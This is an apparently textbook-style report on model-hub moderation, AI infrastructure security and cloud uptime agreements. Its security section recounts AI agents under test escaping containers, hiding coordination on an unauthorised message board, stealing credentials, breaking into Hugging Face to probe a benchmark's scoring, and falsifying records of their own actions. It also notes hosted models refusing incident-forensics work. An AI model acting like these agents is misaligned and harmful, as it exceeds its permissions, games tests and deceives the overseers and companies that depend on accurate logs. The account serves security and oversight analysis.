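Hugging Face published a content policy that August but still had no clear standards for models. A revision in June 2023 applied one list of restrictions to everything on the site. According to Gorwa and Veale, the list covered sexual content made without consent, malicious code, and content promoting dangerous activities such as weapons development. Staff would consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. The policy also barred anything that broke "an applicable license", which led to a different kind of removal.

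In August 2023 Hugging Face took down a model that apparently let users generate audio of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Staff cited the licence of the software behind it, which forbade political activities. The company published the complaint with parts blacked out, so it is unclear whether it came from the software's developers, a government or someone else. A similar model named after Winnie the Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi, also disappeared, but Hugging Face published no complaint about it.

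In 2021, a Beijing industry association asked GitHub, a site for sharing software, to remove similar voice tools. The request relied on Chinese law, and GitHub apparently refused to remove the tools worldwide. Hugging Face's decision had a broader effect, although the rule behind it came from a private developer and would have banned political satire that is legal in many countries. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a hub should enforce whatever conditions a developer writes.

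### GitHub

GitHub, which Microsoft bought in 2018, had faced similar questions about ordinary software for years. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America used a US law against tools that bypass copy protection to demand that GitHub remove youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub complied, but after protests and legal advice it decided the program didn't break the law and restored it. A company with fewer lawyers might have left it offline. GitHub also set up a $1 million fund to help other developers contest such demands.

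In 2021 GitHub removed code that demonstrated how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software that hackers were already exploiting. Security researchers objected that they routinely publish such code once a fix exists, because it helps defenders test their systems. GitHub first proposed banning tools that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower rule against using GitHub's servers to deliver malicious software during an attack, which allowed such code to remain available for study.

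GitHub treated two tools for making deepfakes, or realistic fake images and videos, differently. Faceswap puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Its developers asked people not to use it unethically, and in 2018 GitHub apparently limited downloads to people with an account, then dropped this limit the next year. DeepNude, which turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, had no comparable range of harmless uses. GitHub removed copies of it in 2019 under its ban on sexually obscene content.

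That ban was written for pictures and text, and was a poor fit for software that could produce them. Gorwa and Veale found that by August 2023 there was a broader rule against content "associated with" sexual exploitation or abuse. They also found that several copies of DeepNude still appeared to be on GitHub that autumn, four years after the first removals.

### Civitai

Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, went online in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Users could download models that imitated a particular artist, actor or style, and see sample images from each. When an artist known as SamDoesArts complained about a model that copied their work, Civitai staff left the model online and replied that they would hold a contest for the best imitation.

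The company introduced more detailed rules in mid-2023, after users complained about sexual images and models that appeared to depict children. It banned sexual images of real people and depictions of child abuse. Amazon's image-recognition software checked uploaded pictures, and a person reviewed new pictures from models that uploaders had marked as depicting a real person or a child. Someone who planned to break the rules could avoid this human review by leaving out the mark.

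The rules were also hard to apply to models that could be combined with others. A 2023 investigation by the news site 404 Media found that Civitai hosted many models for making pornography alongside models of celebrities. A model of an actor's face and a model that produced pictures of nude adults might each be acceptable alone, but together they made it easy to create sexual images of the actor. In November 2023 Civitai extended its content rules to all images that users generated on its site, but it couldn't apply them to images made on a user's own computer.

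Gorwa and Veale describe these rules as they stood in 2023, and hubs change them often. Hugging Face, for example, replaced its first policy less than a year after publishing it. The cases are therefore better evidence of the choices hubs face than of what any hub allows in 2026.

### Removal, gates, labels and licences

Removing a model from a hub doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Announcing a stricter rule can also prompt more downloads before it takes effect. After Civitai tightened its rules, one user wrote about spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case the site removed them. When Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers in 2023, someone soon put it on BitTorrent, a network in which users share files directly. Shoggoth, a hub launched that year, used similar technology so that nobody could moderate it.

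Removal can still make a model harder to find, and many people won't search for a copy elsewhere. A hub can get some of this effect without a complete ban by hiding a model from its front page, requiring an account, disabling the version that runs in a browser or switching off one-click deployment to a cloud service. Gorwa and Veale expect these measures to deter casual users more than skilled ones, who can download the model and run it with other software. The measures would have done little to hinder someone like Kilcher, but might have stopped some of the people who tried GPT-4chan out of curiosity.

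Gated access requires users to do something before they can download a model, such as accept a licence and give their contact details. Hugging Face offered this to developers in 2023 but didn't verify the details, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that it may be "friction theatre". For Meta's Llama 2, Hugging Face released the files only to people whose email addresses were on a list supplied from outside Hugging Face. Such a list is a stronger barrier if somebody checks the people on it, but it can't prevent an approved user from passing the model on.

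Labels inform users and leave the decision to them. The usual label is a model card, a document that describes how the developers made a model and its intended use. A hospital could learn from the card that Tarn's training notes came only from adult wards. The card would also help the hub's moderators judge intended use, although a developer with bad intentions could lie in it.

Some licences forbid particular uses. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face has promoted, ban uses such as predicting whether a person will commit a crime or making realistic fake images of people without disclosing that they are fake. The share of models on Hugging Face with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54% in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. A licence gives the developer a legal claim against a user who breaks it, but someone has to discover the violation first. A hub can check whether a modified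 copy on its site breaks the original licence, but it generally can't tell how people use the model elsewhere, such as whether a police force is using it to predict crime.

A developer can package a model with a safety filter that blocks certain prompts or outputs, but anyone with the original files can usually remove the filter.

Hubs also need people who can assess a complaint. A moderator can see at once that a picture is obscene, but may need a scientific test to determine whether a model reproduces private medical notes. Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs", forms listing what someone reporting a model should provide, such as test results or documented misuse. This would move some of the work to the person complaining, and might help hubs reject weak complaints from companies or governments. But a victim of fake sexual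 images may not know which model produced them, so a hub that insisted on a complete pack could ignore people it ought to help.

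## How well are AI infrastructure and MLOps tools protected?

A host's usage rules apply only to people who reach a model through that host. Someone who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without filters or abuse monitoring, and someone who takes over a host's systems can change what its customers receive. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model hub. Both companies published long accounts of the break-in, so it is unusually good evidence of how well such infrastructure withstands a determined attack.

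### What there is to protect, and from whom

The weights of a frontier model are an obvious target because the owner can't recall a stolen copy. Heim and colleagues want security to also cover the model's design, its training data and the algorithmic improvements behind it. A rival could use these to build a similar model without stealing the weights.

For a small model such as Tarn, a fictional model that writes discharge letters, the data matters more than the weights. The notes used to train Tarn describe real patients, and so do the prompts that hospitals send every day. The greatest danger is probably that an attacker could change the model. Someone who replaced version 1.3 in the registry with an altered copy could make Tarn write wrong doses without taking any data out of the developer's systems.

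How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research institute RAND, defined five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
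| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND report judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

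When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. This level of protection is closest to RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well developers should protect future models. These recommendations are targets and don't show what level the company had reached. Outsiders can't easily check either company's security.

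Ordinary cloud security seems to be lower on this scale. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that it stops most opportunistic attackers but not experts with ample resources, which corresponds to roughly level 2.

### What only the host can supply

The host has to provide some protections because customers don't control the building or the hardware. It locks and guards the building, updates the hardware's firmware, and destroys old disks. Heim and colleagues note that many customers could not achieve this baseline on their own.

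Tenant isolation, which keeps customers who share a machine from reaching one another's software and data, also depends on the host. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, while containers, a lighter way to package and run software, share the core of one operating system. A flaw in that core can let an attacker out of a container and into the underlying machine. Customers can choose the stronger isolation of a virtual machine if the host offers it, but they have to trust the host to build it properly.

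Part of the July incident tested this isolation at Modal, a cloud provider that rents out computing power for AI. One of Modal's customers had an application that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. OpenAI's agents took full control of the application's container and used it as a base for further attacks. According to OpenAI, Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its platform or the isolation between customers. This is a single case, and the agents may not have tried hard to get any further, since they were mainly seeking a base with internet access.

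Isolation inside OpenAI's research systems failed. On 9 July, agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their test environment. Ten days later, other agents used a publicly known flaw in Linux to escape a container and eventually gained administrator access to a whole research cluster. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls.

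Hosts and customers share the work of encryption. Most hosts can encrypt stored files and data moving between machines, and the customer may hold the keys. This protects the data on a stolen disk or in an intercepted message. It doesn't help against a thief with an authorised user's password, because the storage service will decrypt the files as usual. Data is normally readable while a chip is processing it, unless the host offers confidential computing.

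Both the host and the customer have to limit insider access. Only the host can restrict which of its technicians may enter the building or manage the machines, and only the customer can decide which of its engineers may copy the model weights. Either can require a second person to approve sensitive actions. OpenAI's incident report also recommends "least privilege", which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. This rule now has to cover AI agents, which work inside a company's systems much as employees do.

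Limits on outgoing data take advantage of how large a model is. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice it. Anthropic described a control of this kind in 2025. Such a limit does little to protect smaller secrets. OpenAI's agents took a private 731-megabyte file from a Hugging Face user's account. At the limited speed, copying a file of that size would take about ten minutes, and copying a password would take almost no time.

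A customer can set these limits on its own machines, but an attacker who takes over the machines may be able to remove the limits. Limits that the host enforces in the surrounding network are harder to remove. OpenAI has since added firewalls designed so that a compromised job can't change its own network boundaries.

### Why MLOps software is a weak point

MLOps tools connect to almost everything else a machine-learning team uses. A scheduler decides which job runs on which machine, so it needs permission to start machines and read training data. An experiment tracker may store model weights, and a registry controls which version of a model goes to users. A gateway passes requests from a company's applications to several model API services, so it holds the keys to all of them. An attacker who takes over one of these tools may get the credentials (keys, passwords and access tokens) for the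 rest.

Michael Clark of the security firm Sysdig investigated an attack that followed this pattern and describes it in *AI agent at the wheel*. The attacker exploited a flaw in marimo, a notebook program in which data scientists write and run code. The attacker then used an AI agent to move from the notebook through several other systems, and copied an internal database within an hour. It was the first AI-driven break-in that Sysdig's researchers had recorded. Notebooks used for experiments often have access to real data.

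The best-documented case is OpenAI's use of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. A package repository stores ready-made software that programs need. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents it was training and testing off the internet but still let them install packages, so it ran a copy of Artifactory that fetched packages for them. This connected Artifactory to both the sealed test environments and the outside world.

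Many of OpenAI's research jobs also shared one Artifactory credential. In May, agents began using it to leave notes for one another, which required no hacking. On 26 June, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access with the shared credential. Their activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July and made it unavailable. OpenAI then rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new jobs and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

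Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. JFrog worked with OpenAI on the fixes, but other organisations that run their own copies of Artifactory will have to install the fixes themselves. OpenAI's account covers only its own systems, so it can't show how many other companies were exposed to the same flaws.

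Agents also replaced Artifactory's stored copy of a trusted piece of test software with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had run the altered copy, but a job that requested the software by its trusted name would have received that copy. Tarn's registry faces the same danger if nothing checks the model for tampering when it loads.

OpenAI's cleanup shows how hard it is to remove an intruder from such a tool. On 13 July, agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials and left material for using it where anyone inside Artifactory could read it. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found this material and created new administrator credentials. OpenAI's staff intervened the next day, removing 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabling 311 repositories that agents had used to communicate.

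### Model and data files that contain code

Loading a model file can run an attacker's code. Some older file formats store instructions for rebuilding the model in memory, and a program that opens the file carries them out. An attacker can hide other instructions among them. Newer formats, such as safetensors, avoid this danger by storing only the weights and a description of how they are arranged, but a model's repository may still contain separate scripts that could be malicious.

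Datasets have had the same problem. Hugging Face's software for loading datasets used to run any script that came with them. According to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*, the company first required users' explicit permission and then removed support for such scripts in July 2025. The blog also cites researchers who monitored more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets on the hub and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts.

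That is about one malicious model in 7,700. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could count only the malicious models they recognised. The risk is small for someone who downloads one popular model, but a company whose software automatically downloads and tests thousands of models would probably download a malicious one.

Hugging Face takes a similar risk whenever it processes an upload, because it has to open a dataset's files on its own machines to show visitors a preview. A year after the company stopped supporting dataset scripts, this process still had two other flaws, and OpenAI's agents found both.

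### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

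Many of the tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of them, nobody can exploit the program through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents that couldn't solve a task kept looking for other ways to pass.

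After the break-in, OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board inside Artifactory. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

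The agents divided up the work. One sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some of those agents delegated parts of their work. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help the others. Others noted that the attack was outside their instructions and refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined it.

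Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's software made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The METR investigation is better evidence of the agents' motive because its researchers could read that reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer a motive from the agents' actions.

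On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset on the hub. They belonged to users and allowed file uploads. The next day, a Saturday, agents uploaded datasets that exploited the two flaws in Hugging Face's processing software. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands in one part of this software to having administrator-level control in several of the company's clusters.

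By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. But failures did little to slow the agents, who could quickly try something else, and defenders had to sort through the evidence of every attempt.

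The agents did little damage compared with the access they had gained. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym and a similar test. They had also read some records of search queries. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at the company, noted that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the cloud, it asked only for a simulation of the result. An attacker who wanted to cause harm would have run the commands for real.

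Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models or datasets that people download, and the company verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI's report adds that agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but Hugging Face's systems never released the change. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns that the agents may still have had the access needed to alter software, even though no altered software reached users.

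### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack while it was under way. The company uses a language model to sort through security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and told the public three days later, when it still did not know who was responsible.

To reconstruct the attack quickly, Hugging Face first tried using Anthropic's Opus and Fable models to read the records. They refused much of the work, because the records were full of attack commands and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an emergency, but says this isn't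 an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

OpenAI had more warning but used it less well. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. The staff on duty traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't understand how important the message board was. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

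OpenAI had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, but the company was judging its own product after the fact, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June nobody stopped the test. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

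OpenAI then had to secure the research model. By 23 July it had reported shutting down every job that used this family of models and had restricted access to the weights. Six days later it found one more version still running. It has since moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the other copies and begun to change the encryption keys. OpenAI urgently wanted to stop this model and still needed almost a week to find every running version. A host trying to find a customer's model without looking at the customer's files would have a much harder task.

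The published evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, and the agents' records were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read most of them. They found that it often made mistakes and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, although the researchers stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Their work did not cover how far the agents got into either company's systems, so the evidence on that comes from the two companies.

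Agents had also learned to falsify records of their own actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR studied contained a false entry, such as a command the agent had not run. All the cases the researchers found were small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. Companies that rely on logs to monitor agents will therefore have to store those logs where the agents can't access them.

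### Consequences for hubs

Hugging Face fixed the two flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and set stricter rules for what may run on its clusters. The agents had done much of their work over a weekend, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

After these repairs, a hub still has to open files from strangers to offer previews, searches and browser versions. It can open them on machines that hold no valuable credentials and can't reach the rest of the company's systems. An attacker who found another flaw would then control only a machine that the hub could delete. The agents got much further because the machines that opened datasets held working production credentials.

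Users' credentials are another weakness. The 14 credentials that the agents found were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face hadn't published them, and users are usually responsible for keeping their passwords secret. But a hub can search public files for credentials it has issued and cancel any it finds, which is more reliable than expecting millions of users never to make a mistake. After the break-in, Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens.

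Better defences cost money, and hubs earn much less than the largest AI developers. In July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build such defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the details of the attack so others could study them.

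### Does ordinary security still stop opportunists?

The break-in supports half of the judgement that Heim and colleagues made in 2024. An attacker that could find unknown flaws and work on many of them at once breached both a major AI developer and the best-known model hub. The other half, that ordinary security stops opportunists, is harder to assess because opportunists may soon be able to use agents like these. OpenAI expects that many other models, including ones anyone can download, will soon have similar abilities.

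The attack would have been expensive to copy in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and allowed some of them far more reasoning than its commercial products allow. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing just to analyse the records. A budget of that size belongs to level 3 on RAND's scale, well above the lone professional of level 2. But costs may fall, and someone trying to break into one company could skip the days these agents spent trying to deceive a scoring system.

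An attacker who used a commercial service would also face safeguards that were missing from the test. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products. Its filters would also have flagged the work as dangerous. These protections are part of the service, so they would not protect against someone who stole the weights or used an open-weight model of similar ability. Weak security at a host that stores such weights could therefore endanger many companies that are not its customers.

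Much of the agents' success depended on ordinary mistakes. They used credentials that people had left on public websites, an application that required no login, one credential shared by many jobs, and a known operating system flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed. Basic precautions would have left the agents fewer routes, but would not have stopped every step, because the agents also found several unknown flaws. Under the shared responsibility model, most of these mistakes were the customer's responsibility. The published accounts describe agents entering Hugging Face's cloud accounts with stolen credentials, rather than by breaking the isolation that a cloud provider maintains between its customers. Stronger data centre security would have made little difference to an intruder who already had working credentials.

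## How much uptime do hosts promise, and how much do they deliver?

A broken cable or a software bug can stop a model as completely as an attack. Hosts set uptime targets in a service-level agreement (SLA), the part of the contract that also states what the customer gets if the host misses the target. AWS's targets for rented servers and Bedrock range from 99.5% to 99.99% of each month. Since October 2025, several outages at AWS and other large hosts have left some customers with far less uptime than that.

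### What counts as downtime

In its *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement*, AWS promises to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep each rented server available 99.5% of the month. The target rises to 99.99% if the customer spreads its servers over at least two availability zones. An availability zone is an isolated site within a cloud region, so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running.

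A server counts as down only if it has no connection to the outside world. The 99.99% promise counts downtime only when all the customer's servers, running in two or more zones, lose their connections at the same time. Suppose the developer of Tarn, the discharge-letter model, runs it on two servers in different zones and one of them loses its connection for a day. The developer can claim for that server under the 99.5% promise, but not under the 99.99% promise. A server that stays connected while its accelerators fail doesn't count as down under either promise.

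The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* sets a 99.9% uptime target for AWS's model API service. For each five-minute interval, AWS calculates the share of a customer's requests that did not fail with error code 500, then averages these shares over the month. Intervals without any requests count as fully available.

A partial failure therefore counts as less downtime than its full duration. On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's own service failed during a 117-minute period, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Under Bedrock's method, that would count as less than 12 minutes of downtime.

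Measured uptime also depends on which error codes the SLA counts. IBTimes UK's *Another Claude Outage Hits Anthropic* (2026) reported that Claude users saw code 529, which means the service is overloaded, during an outage on 29 July. Bedrock's SLA counts only code 500, so a request that failed with code 529 would not lower the uptime figure. A very slow answer or a wrong one, such as a letter with the wrong dose, would not lower it either.

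Both agreements exclude events outside AWS's reasonable control ("force majeure"), internet problems beyond its network, and the customer's mistakes. They also exclude suspensions by AWS, so a deliberate cut-off never counts as downtime under the contract. Bedrock's agreement also excludes faults in underlying software that make a model crash repeatedly. The *Amazon SageMaker Service Level Agreement*, which covers AWS's MLOps platform, follows the same pattern.

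### What the percentages mean

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a 99.9% target allows this much downtime:

43,200 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes

At 99.99% the allowance is about 4 minutes, and at 99.5% it is 3 hours 36 minutes.

Most AI applications depend on several services at once. If a hospital's letter-writing program needs Bedrock, a patient database and a login service, and each is available 99.9% of the time, all three are working together for:

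0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.7% of the month

That leaves about 130 minutes without letters, three times the allowance for a single service. This assumes the three fail independently. If one fault takes down all three, the total is smaller, but the hospital loses them all at once.

One long outage lowers a host's uptime percentage much more than many short ones. A host that is down for 20 hours in a 30-day month is up for 700 of 720 hours, or 97.2%. It would then need more than two years with no other downtime to bring its average back to 99.9%.

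Even an uptime figure of 97.2% can understate the loss. Suppose the hospital uses Tarn for ten hours on each of 22 working days in a month, and outages cover all ten hours on two of those days. The hospital has lost 9% of its working time, but the figure is higher than 91% because the SLA also counts nights and weekends without outages as uptime.

### Why customers get a credit

If availability falls to 97.2% for a month, a Bedrock customer can claim a credit of 25% of that month's Bedrock charges in the affected region. For rented servers, the credit is 30%. A full credit requires availability below 95%, which means more than 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. A hospital that pays $2,000 a month for Tarn would get $500 off future bills after a 20-hour outage. To get the credit, it has to file a claim within about two billing cycles, list every five-minute interval with failures, and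 supply logs that prove them.

The credit is the customer's "sole and exclusive" remedy unless another agreement provides otherwise. AWS won't pay for the doctors' extra hours or for a cancelled operation, probably because a customer's loss bears no relation to its bill and one fault can harm thousands of customers on the same day. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) cites an estimate by the monitoring company New Relic that a high-impact outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. New Relic sells tools for detecting outages, so it has an interest in a high figure, but even a tenth of that would be many times most customers' credits.

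A host that covered such losses would have to charge every customer for the risk, including those whose websites can go down for an afternoon without much harm. So a hospital has to insure itself or prepare for failure. The percentage in an SLA is therefore the uptime below which a discount begins, and is a poor guide to how often the service will fail.

### The record since October 2025

AWS's largest region, Northern Virginia, failed on the night of 19 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how two copies of one program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that much of AWS relies on. One copy was running slowly and overwrote a newer list of addresses with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. The software couldn't repair this,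 so engineers had to fix it by hand.

DynamoDB was back within three hours, but by then the systems that start new servers had a backlog they couldn't clear. AWS counts about 14½ hours of disruption in total. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside AWS, puts the total at more than 15 hours.

Servers that were already running stayed healthy. Tarn would have kept writing letters if it ran on one of them, but its developer might have been unable to add or replace a server for up to 14 hours. Under the compute SLA, failure to start a new server doesn't count as downtime, although AWS may grant a credit at its discretion.

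The worst damage came in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that six months later, AWS announced it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Data held only in Bahrain was also unrecoverable. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its multi-zone services to withstand.

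A developer who had followed the usual advice and stored a model's weights in two Bahraini zones could therefore have lost every copy. The developer would probably get no compensation under the SLA, since an act of war is a standard example of force majeure.

On 7 May, an AWS data centre in Northern Virginia overheated and servers shut down to prevent damage. The failure affected one of the region's six zones. SageMaker and other services were still impaired when ITPro published *The AWS outage explained*, so some teams may have been unable to train or deploy models there. It took 21½ hours for most of the affected systems to recover, according to a tracker run by the company Control Plane and cited by Financial Express (2026).

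Specialist AI clouds have had similar trouble. In March, the power infrastructure supplier for a Nebius data centre went beyond the planned maintenance it had announced and cut off several racks of servers. More unannounced power interruptions followed over the next few hours, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026).

Model API services also fail for reasons of their own. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records that requests to several Claude models returned errors from 04:50 to 07:36 UTC on 24 August. The failure affected the chatbot, the API, and the company's coding and office agents. Anthropic found the cause within about 20 minutes of its first notice but didn't publish what it was. Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* gives the length as 3 hours 24 minutes, measured from Anthropic's first notice to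 its last. Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* reported one user's complaint that agents working overnight would stop partway through their tasks.

Four days later Claude failed again, for almost exactly three hours according to the times in NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage on August 28, 2026* (2026). It had also failed on 5 August and had shorter outages from 18 to 20 August. Anthropic has blamed some earlier outages on demand that exceeded its computing power. One tracking service counted 155 Claude outages between January and late July, while Anthropic's status page typically showed more than 99% uptime over 90 days. These figures can both be correct, because 99% uptime allows more than 21 hours of downtime in 90 days.

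A zone in Google's London region went down on 20 October after an underground cable failed outside the data centre. Google Cloud (2026) reports that engineers had disconnected the second power feed for repairs after finding problems in a generator test six days earlier. The control system still detected voltage on the disconnected feed and treated the building as powered, so it never started the generators, and the batteries ran out within a few minutes.

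Google says the disruption lasted 6 hours 8 minutes, by which time more than 99% of virtual machines were working. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* calls it an eight-hour outage. Vertex AI Workbench, a tool data scientists use to build models, was among the services that stopped in the affected zone. Customers of the bank Revolut couldn't pay by card for several hours, and the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales failed.

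The largest of these outages began at Microsoft on 12 November. A fix installed in July contained a hidden bug that made gateway servers freeze under heavy load. These servers connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine switch moved Teams traffic to the same servers while nearly 14% of them were out of service for an unrelated reason. As servers froze, Microsoft's systems sent their work to the rest, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) explains that a mechanism meant to contain the failure also didn't work.

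Reports of the outage's length differ because they use different end points. Microsoft recorded active impact for 23 hours 50 minutes but did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 UTC on 14 November (El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026)), nearly 36 hours after it started. An early Reuters figure of "more than 12 hours" was correct but incomplete.

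Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had trouble loading and couldn't reach users' emails and files. ChatGPT and Claude lost some of their connections to Microsoft 365, so they returned errors when users asked about their mail or calendars. The models themselves kept running during Microsoft's failure. Claude also had two outages on 13 November, but according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*, Anthropic hasn't attributed them to Microsoft.

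The table compares these outages with the uptime percentages in an SLA. It shows the month's availability for a customer who had no service throughout an outage. This is a worst case, since most customers lost only some functions or some requests.

| Outage | Length | Worst-case availability that month |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Northern Virginia, October 2025 | 14 h 32 min | 98.0% |
| AWS, Northern Virginia, May 2026 | 21 h 30 min | 97.1% |
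| Claude, 24 and 28 August 2026 together | 5 h 45 min | 99.2% |
| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | 6 h 8 min | 99.2% |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | 23 h 50 min | 96.7% |

At Bedrock's rates, even the Microsoft outage would earn a credit of only 25%. The table omits the Gulf sites because some data there is permanently lost.

### When a safeguard stops working

An outage is a safety problem first for the people who depend on the service. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reported that the Microsoft failure disrupted urgent cancer referrals and led some British hospitals to cancel operations and go back to paper records. These hospitals had lost email and related services, not a medical AI system. But a ward that had relied on Tarn for two years might find it harder to return to paper than one that had never used it, particularly if its staff had not practised.

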